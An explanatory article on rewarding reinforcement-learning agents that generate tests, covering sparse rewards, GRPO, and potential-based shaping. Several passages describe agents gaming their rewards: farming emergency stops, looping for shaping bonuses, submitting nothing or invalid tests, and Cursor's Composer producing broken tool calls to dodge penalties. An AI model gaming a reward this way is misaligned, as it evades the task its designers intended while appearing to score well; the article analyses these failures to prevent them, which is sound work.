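# Reward Shaping, Sparse End-of-Episode Rewards and Unintended Shortcuts in Agents That Learn to Generate Tests

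## What a learned test-generation agent is and how it is rewarded

A test-generation agent is a program that learns to produce tests for another system through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Its output may be an input, a whole scenario or a piece of test code. The controller, program or model being tested is called the *system under test*. Some agents steer a simulated pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Others are language models that write unit tests, the short programs developers use to check a single function.

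The reward that matters to the designer comes only at the end of a test, when it becomes clear whether the test exposed a fault, exposed nothing, or was invalid. Most tests expose nothing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers often run searches for faults late in development, on mature systems whose failures can be extremely rare. An agent rewarded only for finding a fault may therefore go a very long time without a signal. To give it more frequent feedback, designers add intermediate rewards, such as for coming close to a collision or reaching code that no earlier test reached. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning considerably, but it also gives the agent a second way to get reward, and sometimes the agent settles on that one and finds few faults or none.

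### A toy tester

Suppose a tester is learning to test a simulated ticket machine at a railway station. At each step it can insert a coin or press a button, and its job is to find a sequence of actions that makes the machine issue a ticket for less than the fare. The *state* is what the tester observes before each step (the display, the money inserted so far and the number of steps left). The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The tester learns by changing its policy.

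An *episode* is one run from the idle screen to the end, and it lasts at most H steps. It can end in three ways. If the machine issues an underpaid ticket, the tester has found a valid fault and receives +1. If the tester does something no customer could do, such as pushing a coin through a closed slot, the test is invalid and the tester receives −c. If H steps pass without either, the tester receives −d. The designer chooses c and d, and either may be zero. All three are *terminal rewards*, which come only when an episode ends, and every earlier step gives a reward of zero. If c and d are both zero and faults are rare, the reward is *sparse*, meaning that nearly all steps and episodes give the tester nothing to learn from.

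What the tester maximises is the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. In the toy case only the last reward can differ from zero, so a fault that lies k steps ahead is worth γ^k now. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99: a terminal reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, which is a mild push towards finishing sooner. With γ = 0 the tester would respond only to the reward of the current step. With γ = 1 timing drops out altogether, and the expected return of a policy is

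$$p - cq - d(1 - p - q),$$

where p is the probability that an episode ends in a valid fault and q the probability that it ends in an invalid test. Whatever else the designer believes about good testing has no influence on the tester unless it enters this expression.

### Which failures count

A test-generation agent earns its reward when another system fails. In chess, the rules define a win, but there are usually no existing rules for which failures count, so someone has to write them.

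The survey by Corso and colleagues formalizes testing for machines that move through the physical world. An adversary (the tester) chooses disturbances x, the simulator turns them into a trajectory of states f(x), and a failure is any trajectory that violates a stated safety property. For two aircraft, the property might be that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, which a computer can check. But the property concerns the system and its surroundings together, so a tester that controls the surroundings can sometimes cause a violation in which the system did nothing wrong.

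Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely sequence of events ending in failure. When Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) applied it to self-driving cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, some of the failures it found were pedestrians colliding with a car that had already stopped. The researchers then counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the time steps. The numbers in those rules (how hard a car must brake, how fast it may accelerate) affect which failures the search finds, and the researchers advise industrial users to choose them with care. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), who tested a factory robot with a simulated worker in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, excluded from the start collisions in which the worker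 walks into a stationary robot or runs into a moving one from behind, because in their view neither reflects a flaw in the robot. Both teams' criteria are judgements about blame, and the agent has access to them only through the reward.

The part of a software test that decides whether an output is correct is called the *oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and the oracle needs some authority to establish that this is correct. The calendar rules provide that authority, but most software has no comparable official standard. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has one true oracle, since engineers may have different expectations. Its practical suggestion is to let the author of a code change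 decide. Training experiments can avoid the problem by treating a reference program as correct by definition, which works as long as that program is in fact correct.

### Soundness, discrimination and mutation score

The leap-year rule fits in three lines of Python:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    century = year % 100 == 0
    return year % 400 == 0 if century else year % 4 == 0
```

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, look for two properties in a test, *soundness* and *discrimination*. A test is sound if a correct system passes it. The test `assert is_leap(1900)` is unsound because 1900 was not a leap year, so the function above fails it despite being correct. A test discriminates if a faulty system fails it while a correct one passes. The test `assert is_leap(2000) is not None` is sound, and it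 executes every line of the function, so a tool that measures line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) would report 100%. Yet it passes whether the function returns true or false. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) uses an assertion of the same form to explain why running code differs from checking it.

The reward has to account for both properties. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded only for soundness learns trivial tests like the one just given. Without soundness in the reward, a test that expects a nonsensical answer looks very successful, because every program fails it, including the faulty ones. The same idea applies fairly directly to simulators, where a pedestrian who walks into a parked car is the counterpart of an unsound test, since even a faultless car would "fail" it.

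Soundness is easy to check against a reference program. Discrimination needs faulty programs, and the standard way to get them is to make them. Mutation testing takes the program and produces many copies, or *mutants*, each with one small deliberate change. A test suite kills a mutant, in the definition that *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) uses, if it fails on the mutant and passes on the original. The *mutation score* is the percentage of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out "equivalent" mutants, whose behaviour is the same as the original's on every input. Here are four mutants of `is_leap`, with three tests that check for the right answer in 2000, 1900 and 2024:

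| Change to the function | Test for 2000 | Test for 1900 | Test for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 becomes 300 | fails | passes | passes |
| first `==` becomes `!=` | passes | fails | fails |
| last `==` becomes `!=` | passes | passes | fails |
| 100 becomes 50 | passes | passes | passes |

The fourth mutant is equivalent to the original function because an odd multiple of 50 is never divisible by 4, so the function returns false for it either way. The test for 2000 alone catches one of the other three mutants, and adding the test for 2024 brings the score to 100%. The `is not None` test scores zero.

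A perfect mutation score still depends on which mutants were used. A programmer who forgot the century exception would write a function that returns `year % 4 == 0`, and it would pass both of the tests that earned the perfect score. Only the test for 1900, which added nothing to the score, catches that mistake. Mutation score is therefore also a proxy, though the evidence suggests it is a better one than coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites work by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size. It also cites other work in which detecting mutants did correlate with detecting real faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%.

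Some tests do not run, so whether they are sound never comes up. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), suites from a DeepSeek model averaged close to 100% line coverage when they ran, but they did not run for 75% to 93% of the classes under test. Averaging coverage over only the suites that ran leaves out these failures. For a learning agent, such a crash is another way for an episode to end in an invalid test.

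### Kinds of agent, and how language models learn from a group

Research on learned testing deals mostly with four kinds of agent. Agents in driving simulations, and similar ones in aviation and robotics, control pedestrians, other vehicles or sensor noise, and an episode is one encounter. Explorers of games and apps, such as the toy tester, press keys or tap buttons to find crashes or places where a player gets stuck. Unit-test writers are language models that receive a function or a problem description and produce test code. Test-prompt generators are also language models, but they test another language model, and the fault is a reply that the other model should not have given. Deciding what counts as such a reply is harder than detecting a crash, and a third model often makes that judgment.

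For the language models, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The episode is usually one complete answer. A half-written test cannot run, so the reward comes at the end.

Many of these models learn through GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G outputs, obtains a reward r_i for each, and computes an *advantage*

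$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose one test out of eight exposes the fault and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful test gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight earn the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. This is common on hard material: with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that hard prompts contributed to 2.14 training steps per run on average, against 5.26 for easy ones. The division by the standard deviation has its critics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it inflates the advantages of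 nearly unanimous groups relative to evenly split ones, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out.

### Specification gaming

An agent games its specification, or *reward hacks*, when it satisfies the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. A public catalogue of examples did much to popularize the term "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described the catalogue when it had about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

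In testing, Huck and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is the simulator, which may contain bugs or simplify too much. If the simulated ticket machine accepts coins while it restarts and the real one does not, the toy tester may find a fault that exists only in the simulation. The other cause is a reward that differs from what the designer intended. Suppose the designer tries to help the tester by giving it 0.05 for every error message on the display, believing that error messages tend to come before faults. With H = 50 and no discounting, a tester that provokes an error at every step collects 2.5 per episode, whereas finding a fault gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This kind of *reward farming* happened in the robot study, where the simulated worker learned to set off the robot's emergency stop repeatedly instead of colliding with it. Huck and colleagues also warn of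 the opposite pattern, in which an agent forces an episode to end too early.

Designers often fail to foresee such behaviour. One reason, according to Huck and colleagues, is that they write the reward for single states and actions, whereas the agent maximises the sum over whole episodes, and it is hard to tell from the individual rewards which behaviour will maximise that sum. Better learning algorithms do not help, and Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

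Gaming is harder to recognise in testing because the tester's job is to find loopholes. The tester succeeds when it finds one in the ticket machine, but exploiting one in the simulator or the reward counts as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. For example, a tester that gets a cheap ticket by cutting the power at just the right moment receives a reward of +1 whether the machine has a serious flaw or the simulator models power cuts badly.

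## Theory: what rewards given only at the end of an episode teach

The toy tester learns only from three numbers (+1, −c and −d) and when they arrive. A little algebra before training can show which behaviour a given choice favours. This is worth doing because some choices that seem harmless make it best for the tester to submit nothing or to fail on purpose.

### When a test is worth submitting

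Suppose the tester has come across a trick that sometimes works. If a coin goes in just as the slot closes, the machine may miscount and issue an underpaid ticket, which earns +1. If the slot has already closed, the test is invalid and costs c. The tester can also do nothing until time runs out, and for now this costs nothing (d = 0). If the trick works with probability p, trying it has an expected reward of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

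$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With c = 0.25, trying is better than submitting nothing if the trick works more than 20% of the time. The threshold rises to 50% at c = 1, 75% at c = 3 and 99% at c = 99. A tester that never becomes reliable enough to pass the 99% threshold does best by submitting nothing, for a return of exactly zero. At c = 0, any chance of success justifies a submission, so the tester has no reason to avoid invalid tests. A penalty d for running out of time lowers the threshold to (c − d)/(1 + c), and once d reaches c, any guess with some chance of success beats submitting nothing.

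In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in reverse to evaluate language models. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, they propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has applied the rule to its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. In the simplified reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so showing a suggestion has positive expected reward if users would accept it more than 25% of the time. (Only the ratio of penalty to reward matters, so this is the case c = 1/3.) The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a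 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives a model a single tolerance for risk. A team running tests overnight may accept many more invalid tests than a developer who has to stop work for each test. The same paper reports that an earlier attempt to state the confidence threshold in the prompt failed to produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds.

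The algebra also assumes that the designer has assigned a reward to every way an episode can end. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor missed two of them when it trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. The team was discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a real attempt had a negative expected reward and a broken tool call had none, so Composer learned to produce broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward. A test-generation pipeline that discards every run in which the simulator crashes would likewise let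 its agent avoid a negative reward by causing a crash.

The threshold describes the best policy, but a tester starts with a poor one. If 1% of early attempts succeed and c = 1, the average attempt earns −0.98. Training then makes all attempts less likely, possibly before the tester has learned to tell good ones from bad, and once it stops submitting, it has nothing left to learn from.

### Shallow faults and early exits

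With γ = 0.99, a fault found at step 5 is worth 0.95 at the start of the episode, one at step 50 is worth 0.61, and one at step 100 is worth 0.37. A tester that can pursue only one fault will choose the one at step 100 over the one at step 5 only if success there is about 2.6 times as likely. Discounting therefore favours shallow faults that are quick to find, even if the designer cares more about deep ones. It does not change the submission threshold, because +1 and −c arrive at the same step and shrink by the same factor. But it does give a tester that expects a penalty a reason to delay, since a penalty of 1 at step 100 counts for only 0.37.

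*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all language-model training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, so a reward's timing does not affect its value. The survey suggests lowering γ as a lightweight way to keep outputs short. In a model that writes tests, this would presumably favour simple tests as well.

Another way to hurry the tester is to charge a cost k for every step. (The cost need not stand for time: adaptive stress testing charges its agent for unlikely events.) Suppose a fault earns R, and ending without one costs P, whether the tester gives up now or fails later. Let q now stand for the chance of finding a fault by continuing for T more steps. Continuing has an expected value of qR − (1 − q)P − kT, and giving up is worth −P, so continuing pays only if

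$$q(R+P) > kT.$$

With R = 1, P = 0.25, k = 0.01 and T = 50, the tester needs a 40% chance of success for a full episode to be better than failing at once. A beginner with a 10% chance expects to lose 0.625 by trying and only about 0.25 by submitting an invalid test immediately, so it learns to produce an invalid test as fast as possible. Raising the penalty enough to keep it trying would require P above 4. If that penalty applied to both invalid and empty tests, the two would be equally bad and the submission threshold would disappear. Cutting k to 0.002 is a milder change and lowers the required chance to 8%.

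### Survival and termination bias

A step penalty is a special case of adding a constant b to the reward of every step. If all episodes last H steps, this changes every policy's undiscounted return by bH and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the tester can end an episode, the change is b times the episode's length, which depends on the policy. With b = 0.03, H = 50 and no other penalties, idling to the end earns 1.5, while finding a fault at step 10 earns only 1.3. Finding a fault at the last step earns the most, 2.5, so even a tester that can find a fault earlier gains by delaying it. With b = −0.03, idling to the end returns −1.5, while a quick invalid test returns only slightly less than −c.

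The standard way to analyse this is to add an *absorbing state*, which the episode enters when it ends and never leaves, and in which every reward is zero. Adding b to the reward at each real step but not in the absorbing state makes continuing the episode more attractive relative to ending it. Adding b at every step in the absorbing state as well would restore the balance. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.03, those extra rewards have a total discounted value of 0.03 × 0.99/0.01 = 2.97, so the designer could get the same effect by adding 2.97 to the reward when an episode ends.

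Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the implicit zero reward after an episode ends distorts a family of imitation learning methods. These methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and reward the agent for fooling it. One common reward formula gives only positive values and another gives only negative ones. In a three-state example with positive rewards, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back once before reaching the goal collects the reward for the first move twice. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns 1.06 and the direct route 0.77. The direct route would win only if the reward for the first move were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and in the example it is 63%.

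The researchers also measured how much an agent can learn from a constant reward alone. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright, and falling ends the episode. They used an untrained discriminator that gave the same output for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. On robot-arm tasks in which the agent should finish quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations and a trained discriminator.

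Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two distortions *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that the remedy does not handle tasks with several kinds of ending. The toy tester has such a task. A single reward for "finished" would treat an underpaid ticket and a coin pushed through a closed slot the same way, so each ending needs its own reward.

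### Rare successes and all-failure groups

These calculations compare policies, but a tester can learn which policy is better only if it sometimes succeeds. If each episode succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. Faults that require long action sequences are especially hard to find by chance. A tester that chooses uniformly at random among four actions takes 4⁶ = 4,096 episodes on average to find a fault that requires six particular actions at the start of an episode, and almost 17 million to find one that requires twelve. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain.

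For GRPO, what counts is whether a group contains a success at all. The chance that a group of 16 has none is (1 − p)¹⁶:

| Chance of success per output | Average outputs until the first success | Chance that a group of 16 has none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.98 |

When every output in a group gets the same reward, all of their advantages are zero. GRPO multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its advantage, so the reward produces no gradient. Xu and colleagues, who use two stages to train models to write unit tests, observed near-zero rewards for long periods when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to produce full counterexamples from the start.

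A designer might hope to get more out of failures by charging −1 for them instead of 0. Under GRPO this makes no difference. Suppose a fraction f of the group succeeds and earns a, and the rest earn b, with a greater than b. The mean is b + f(a − b) and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(f(1 − f)), so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

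Both a and b cancel, so rewards of +1 and 0 train the model in exactly the same way as +1 and −1. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every episode fails.

A penalty matters only if there is a third outcome. Take a group of eight outputs in which one exposes a valid fault (+1), three are invalid (−c) and four are empty (0):

| Penalty c | Advantage of the valid fault | Advantage of each empty output | Advantage of each invalid test |
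|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1.26 |

At c = 0, training discourages empty outputs as much as invalid ones. At c = 1 it encourages empty outputs, and at c = 3 it encourages the four empty outputs, taken together, twice as strongly as the one output that found a fault.

Groups without a success now produce a gradient as well, but it only favours empty outputs. If half of the outputs are invalid and half are empty, their advantages are −1 and +1. The size of c cancels again, so a penalty of 0.005 has the same effect as a penalty of 5. Training can therefore favour empty outputs even when the chance of success is above the submission threshold. Suppose half of the outputs in a group of 16 are submissions, each with a 1% chance of success. With c = 0.005 the threshold is about 0.5%, so submitting has the higher expected reward.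 Yet 92% of groups contain no success, and each of them pushes towards empty outputs at full strength, which far outweighs the push from the other 8%. Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, avoids this problem because the effect of a small penalty stays small.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Training normally combines rewards for success with penalties for failure, but experimenters can separate them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using either only the correct answers (each rewarded +1) or only the incorrect ones (each rewarded −1). They had to switch off advantage normalisation, because normalising identical rewards would have left no signal. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least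 one of k attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but at large k it also reflects the variety of the attempts. Pass@k at large k is arguably more relevant to testers, since running hundreds of tests often takes few resources and a single test can expose the fault.

The results for one of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the MATH test problems and the AIME 2025 competition were as follows, in per cent:

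| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on correct answers alone improved the first attempt, but the model then solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. Training on incorrect answers alone did about as well on the first attempt without that loss. The gain from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 amounts to two problems, since the set has only 30. The drop from 96.9% to 91.2% on MATH is stronger evidence because that set is much larger.

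The explanation is how an update moves probability between tokens. Suppose the model gives the next token A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and it samples A. If the answer turns out to be correct, the update raises A's score in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and lowers B's and C's in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06. Repeated many times, this concentrates the probability on whatever succeeded first. If the answer is wrong, A's score falls, and B's and C's rise in proportion to the probability they already had. With negative-only training, the updates also stop once the mistakes stop. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, stayed close to its original level with negative-only training and fell quickly with positive-only training. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in open-ended question answering. The drawback for test generation is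 that the freed probability goes mostly to tests the model was already likely to produce, which may not include the test that exposes a rare fault.

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, but not when they kept the correct answers at one-tenth weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got less favourable results. Positive-only and negative-only training each damaged performance on a version of Qwen already trained on another model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training led the model to guess answers without working them out, and negative-only training ended in garbled text. They attribute the garbling to constantly moving probability away from likely tokens, which eventually makes irrelevant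 ones likely. On the third model, they got the best validation results by giving correct answers half the weight of incorrect ones. Both teams therefore kept some positive reward but weighted it less than the negative.

A separate argument for relying on failures is that a failing result is often more trustworthy than a passing one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, basing rewards only on the few public tests that came with each problem. A program that fails such a test is certainly wrong. But on one benchmark, 64.5% of the passing programs that Qwen3-4B wrote before this training were wrong too, so rewarding a pass often rewards a mistake. Test generation has a similar asymmetry, since a reference program can prove a test unsound but cannot show that a sound one is useful.

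The NOPO method lowers the probability of only the outputs that failed. On the CodeContests benchmark, the untrained model solved 25.0% of problems in one attempt and 51.1% within 512 attempts. GRPO raised the one-attempt score to 37.2% but lowered the 512-attempt score to 48.5%. NOPO raised the one-attempt score only to 26.9%, but raised the 512-attempt score to 67.0%. These runs used the same problems for training and evaluation, although the training reward never used the hidden tests that decided the final scores. On three other programming benchmarks, the average score with 16 attempts was 23.7% without training, 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO. None of these experiments trained a model to generate tests, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to models that do.

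NOPO multiplies each group's update by the share of outputs that passed, so a group in which every output failed has no effect. Xu, He and colleagues argue that such a group indicates what the model should avoid, but not where the probability should go instead. Plain negative-only training applies its strongest updates to these groups, and it averaged 38.5% on unseen benchmarks in their comparison, against 41.4% with the weighting. Even with the weighting, they had to monitor entropy and keep a checkpoint from before it got out of control. A tester that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would still learn nothing from 85% of its groups of 16, the same share as under GRPO.

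## Theory: when intermediate rewards leave the goal intact and when they change it

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

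Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states in which every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 every two steps, and without discounting or a time limit the total eventually exceeds any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back solves the problem, because a round trip then totals −2, as it does without the bonus.

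### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper whose title Klassen's slides share, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough score for how promising the state looks. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

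With potential-based shaping, a policy is optimal with the added rewards exactly when it is optimal without them, whatever scores the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one by the time it arrives:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

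Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also works from any later state, where the values of all available actions shift by the same Φ(s). Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

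Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Suppose there is no discounting and two routes connect the same two states. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both. If another shaping reward adds 0.3 more to the first route than to the second, there is some environment where the second route is better by 0.2 under the original reward, and the agent will choose the wrong route there. The same shaping reward may do no harm in another environment. For example, a constant reward per step is harmless when all episodes have the same length.

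### Why endings need a potential of zero

The term γ^TΦ(s_T) vanishes only if the final state has a potential of zero. Grześ (2017) analyses this condition in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Programmers can easily violate this condition by accident, because they naturally apply one formula for the potential to every state, including the last.

Take the toy tester with its original rewards (+1 for a fault, −0.25 for an invalid test, 0 for running out of time) and no discounting. The designer thinks faults tend to occur around the coin slot, and sets a potential of 0.5 for any state with a coin in the slot and 0 for the idle screen. If the tester pushes a coin through the closed slot, the episode ends with a coin in the slot. Under the same formula, the tester keeps the 0.5, so the invalid test is worth 0.25 instead of −0.25, which is better than the 0 for idling until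 time runs out. If the potential is zero at every ending, the last step subtracts the 0.5 and the invalid test is worth −0.25 again.

In Klassen's bicycle chain, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm because every episode ends at the goal, so every policy keeps the same 9. This doesn't hold for the toy tester, whose episodes can end in three ways. Running out of time is probably the easiest to overlook. If a test stops at step H while the machine is in a promising state, and the program leaves that state's potential in place, the tester earns a reward for a near miss. The designer may want to reward near misses, but doing so changes the terminal reward and needs the same thought as c and d.

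### An approach-and-retreat loop

Riding the bicycle in circles has a simple counterpart in testing. Suppose exposing a fault now earns 100 and ends the episode, which can last at most 300 steps. One action brings the ticket machine into a suspicious state. From there, a second action either exposes the fault or returns the machine to the idle screen. The designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent reaches the suspicious state but forgets to add a penalty for returning to the idle screen.

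A tester that approaches and retreats over and over collects the bonus on every other step, for a total of

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{298} = \frac{1 - \gamma^{300}}{1 - \gamma^2},$$

or simply 150 if γ = 1. Exposing the fault straight away earns one bonus and then the 100, or 1 + 100γ.

| Discount factor | Loop for all 300 steps | Expose the fault at once | Loop, then expose the fault at step 300 |
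|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 101 | 250 |
| 0.999 | 130 | 101 | 204 |
| 0.99 | 48 | 100 | 53 |

At γ = 0.99, the bonus does not change the best policy, even though it is not potential-based. Looping becomes the best policy at about γ = 0.997 and remains so at 0.999. Few designers would expect such a small change in γ to determine whether their agent finds faults. Training frameworks for language models mostly use γ = 1, the worst case in the table.

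The last column shows that at high discount factors, the best policy is to keep collecting the bonus for as long as possible and expose the fault on the final step. A designer who counts faults per episode would see nothing wrong, but each fault takes 300 steps when 2 would have been enough.

Even at γ = 0.99, a tester early in training can get stuck in the loop. Suppose an attempt to expose the fault succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt ends the episode with nothing. The expected return from trying is then 1 + 99p, which exceeds the loop's 48 only if p is above about 47%. A tester that succeeds one time in ten gets a far higher return by staying in the loop, where it gets no practice at exposing faults.

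With potential-based shaping, the suspicious state has a potential of 1, and the idle screen and all endings have a potential of 0. Approaching the suspicious state earns γ. Retreating gives a reward of −1 one step later, which is discounted to −γ, so the loop totals zero at every discount factor. Exposing the fault earns γ for the approach and 100 − 1 = 99 at the next step, for a discounted total of γ + 99γ = 100γ, the same as without shaping.

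### What the theorem leaves open about learning

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal. It does not guarantee that an agent will find one within the available training time, or that shaping will help. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports substantial reductions in learning time with potentials based on distance and on subgoals. Klassen explains that a good potential would be one where Φ(s) equalled the best return achievable from s, because the shaped problem would then have an optimal value of zero everywhere and would be easy to learn. A designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In Klassen's slides, for an agent crossing a grid where moves go astray 20% of the time, the estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

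Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, both make identical updates. Their Q-values differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values behaves identically in both. In this setting, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates, which experience then corrects.

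Poor initial Q-values can still make learning very slow. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. Suppose every Q-value starts at −5, with γ = 0.99. An action that earns no reward gets a new estimate slightly above −5, which is higher than the estimates for untried actions, so the tester repeats it. If every value starts at +5, the same action's estimate drops slightly below 5 and the tester tries something else. A designer who gives low potentials to unfamiliar parts of a program may therefore discourage the tester from exploring them for a very long time, although the optimal policy is unchanged.

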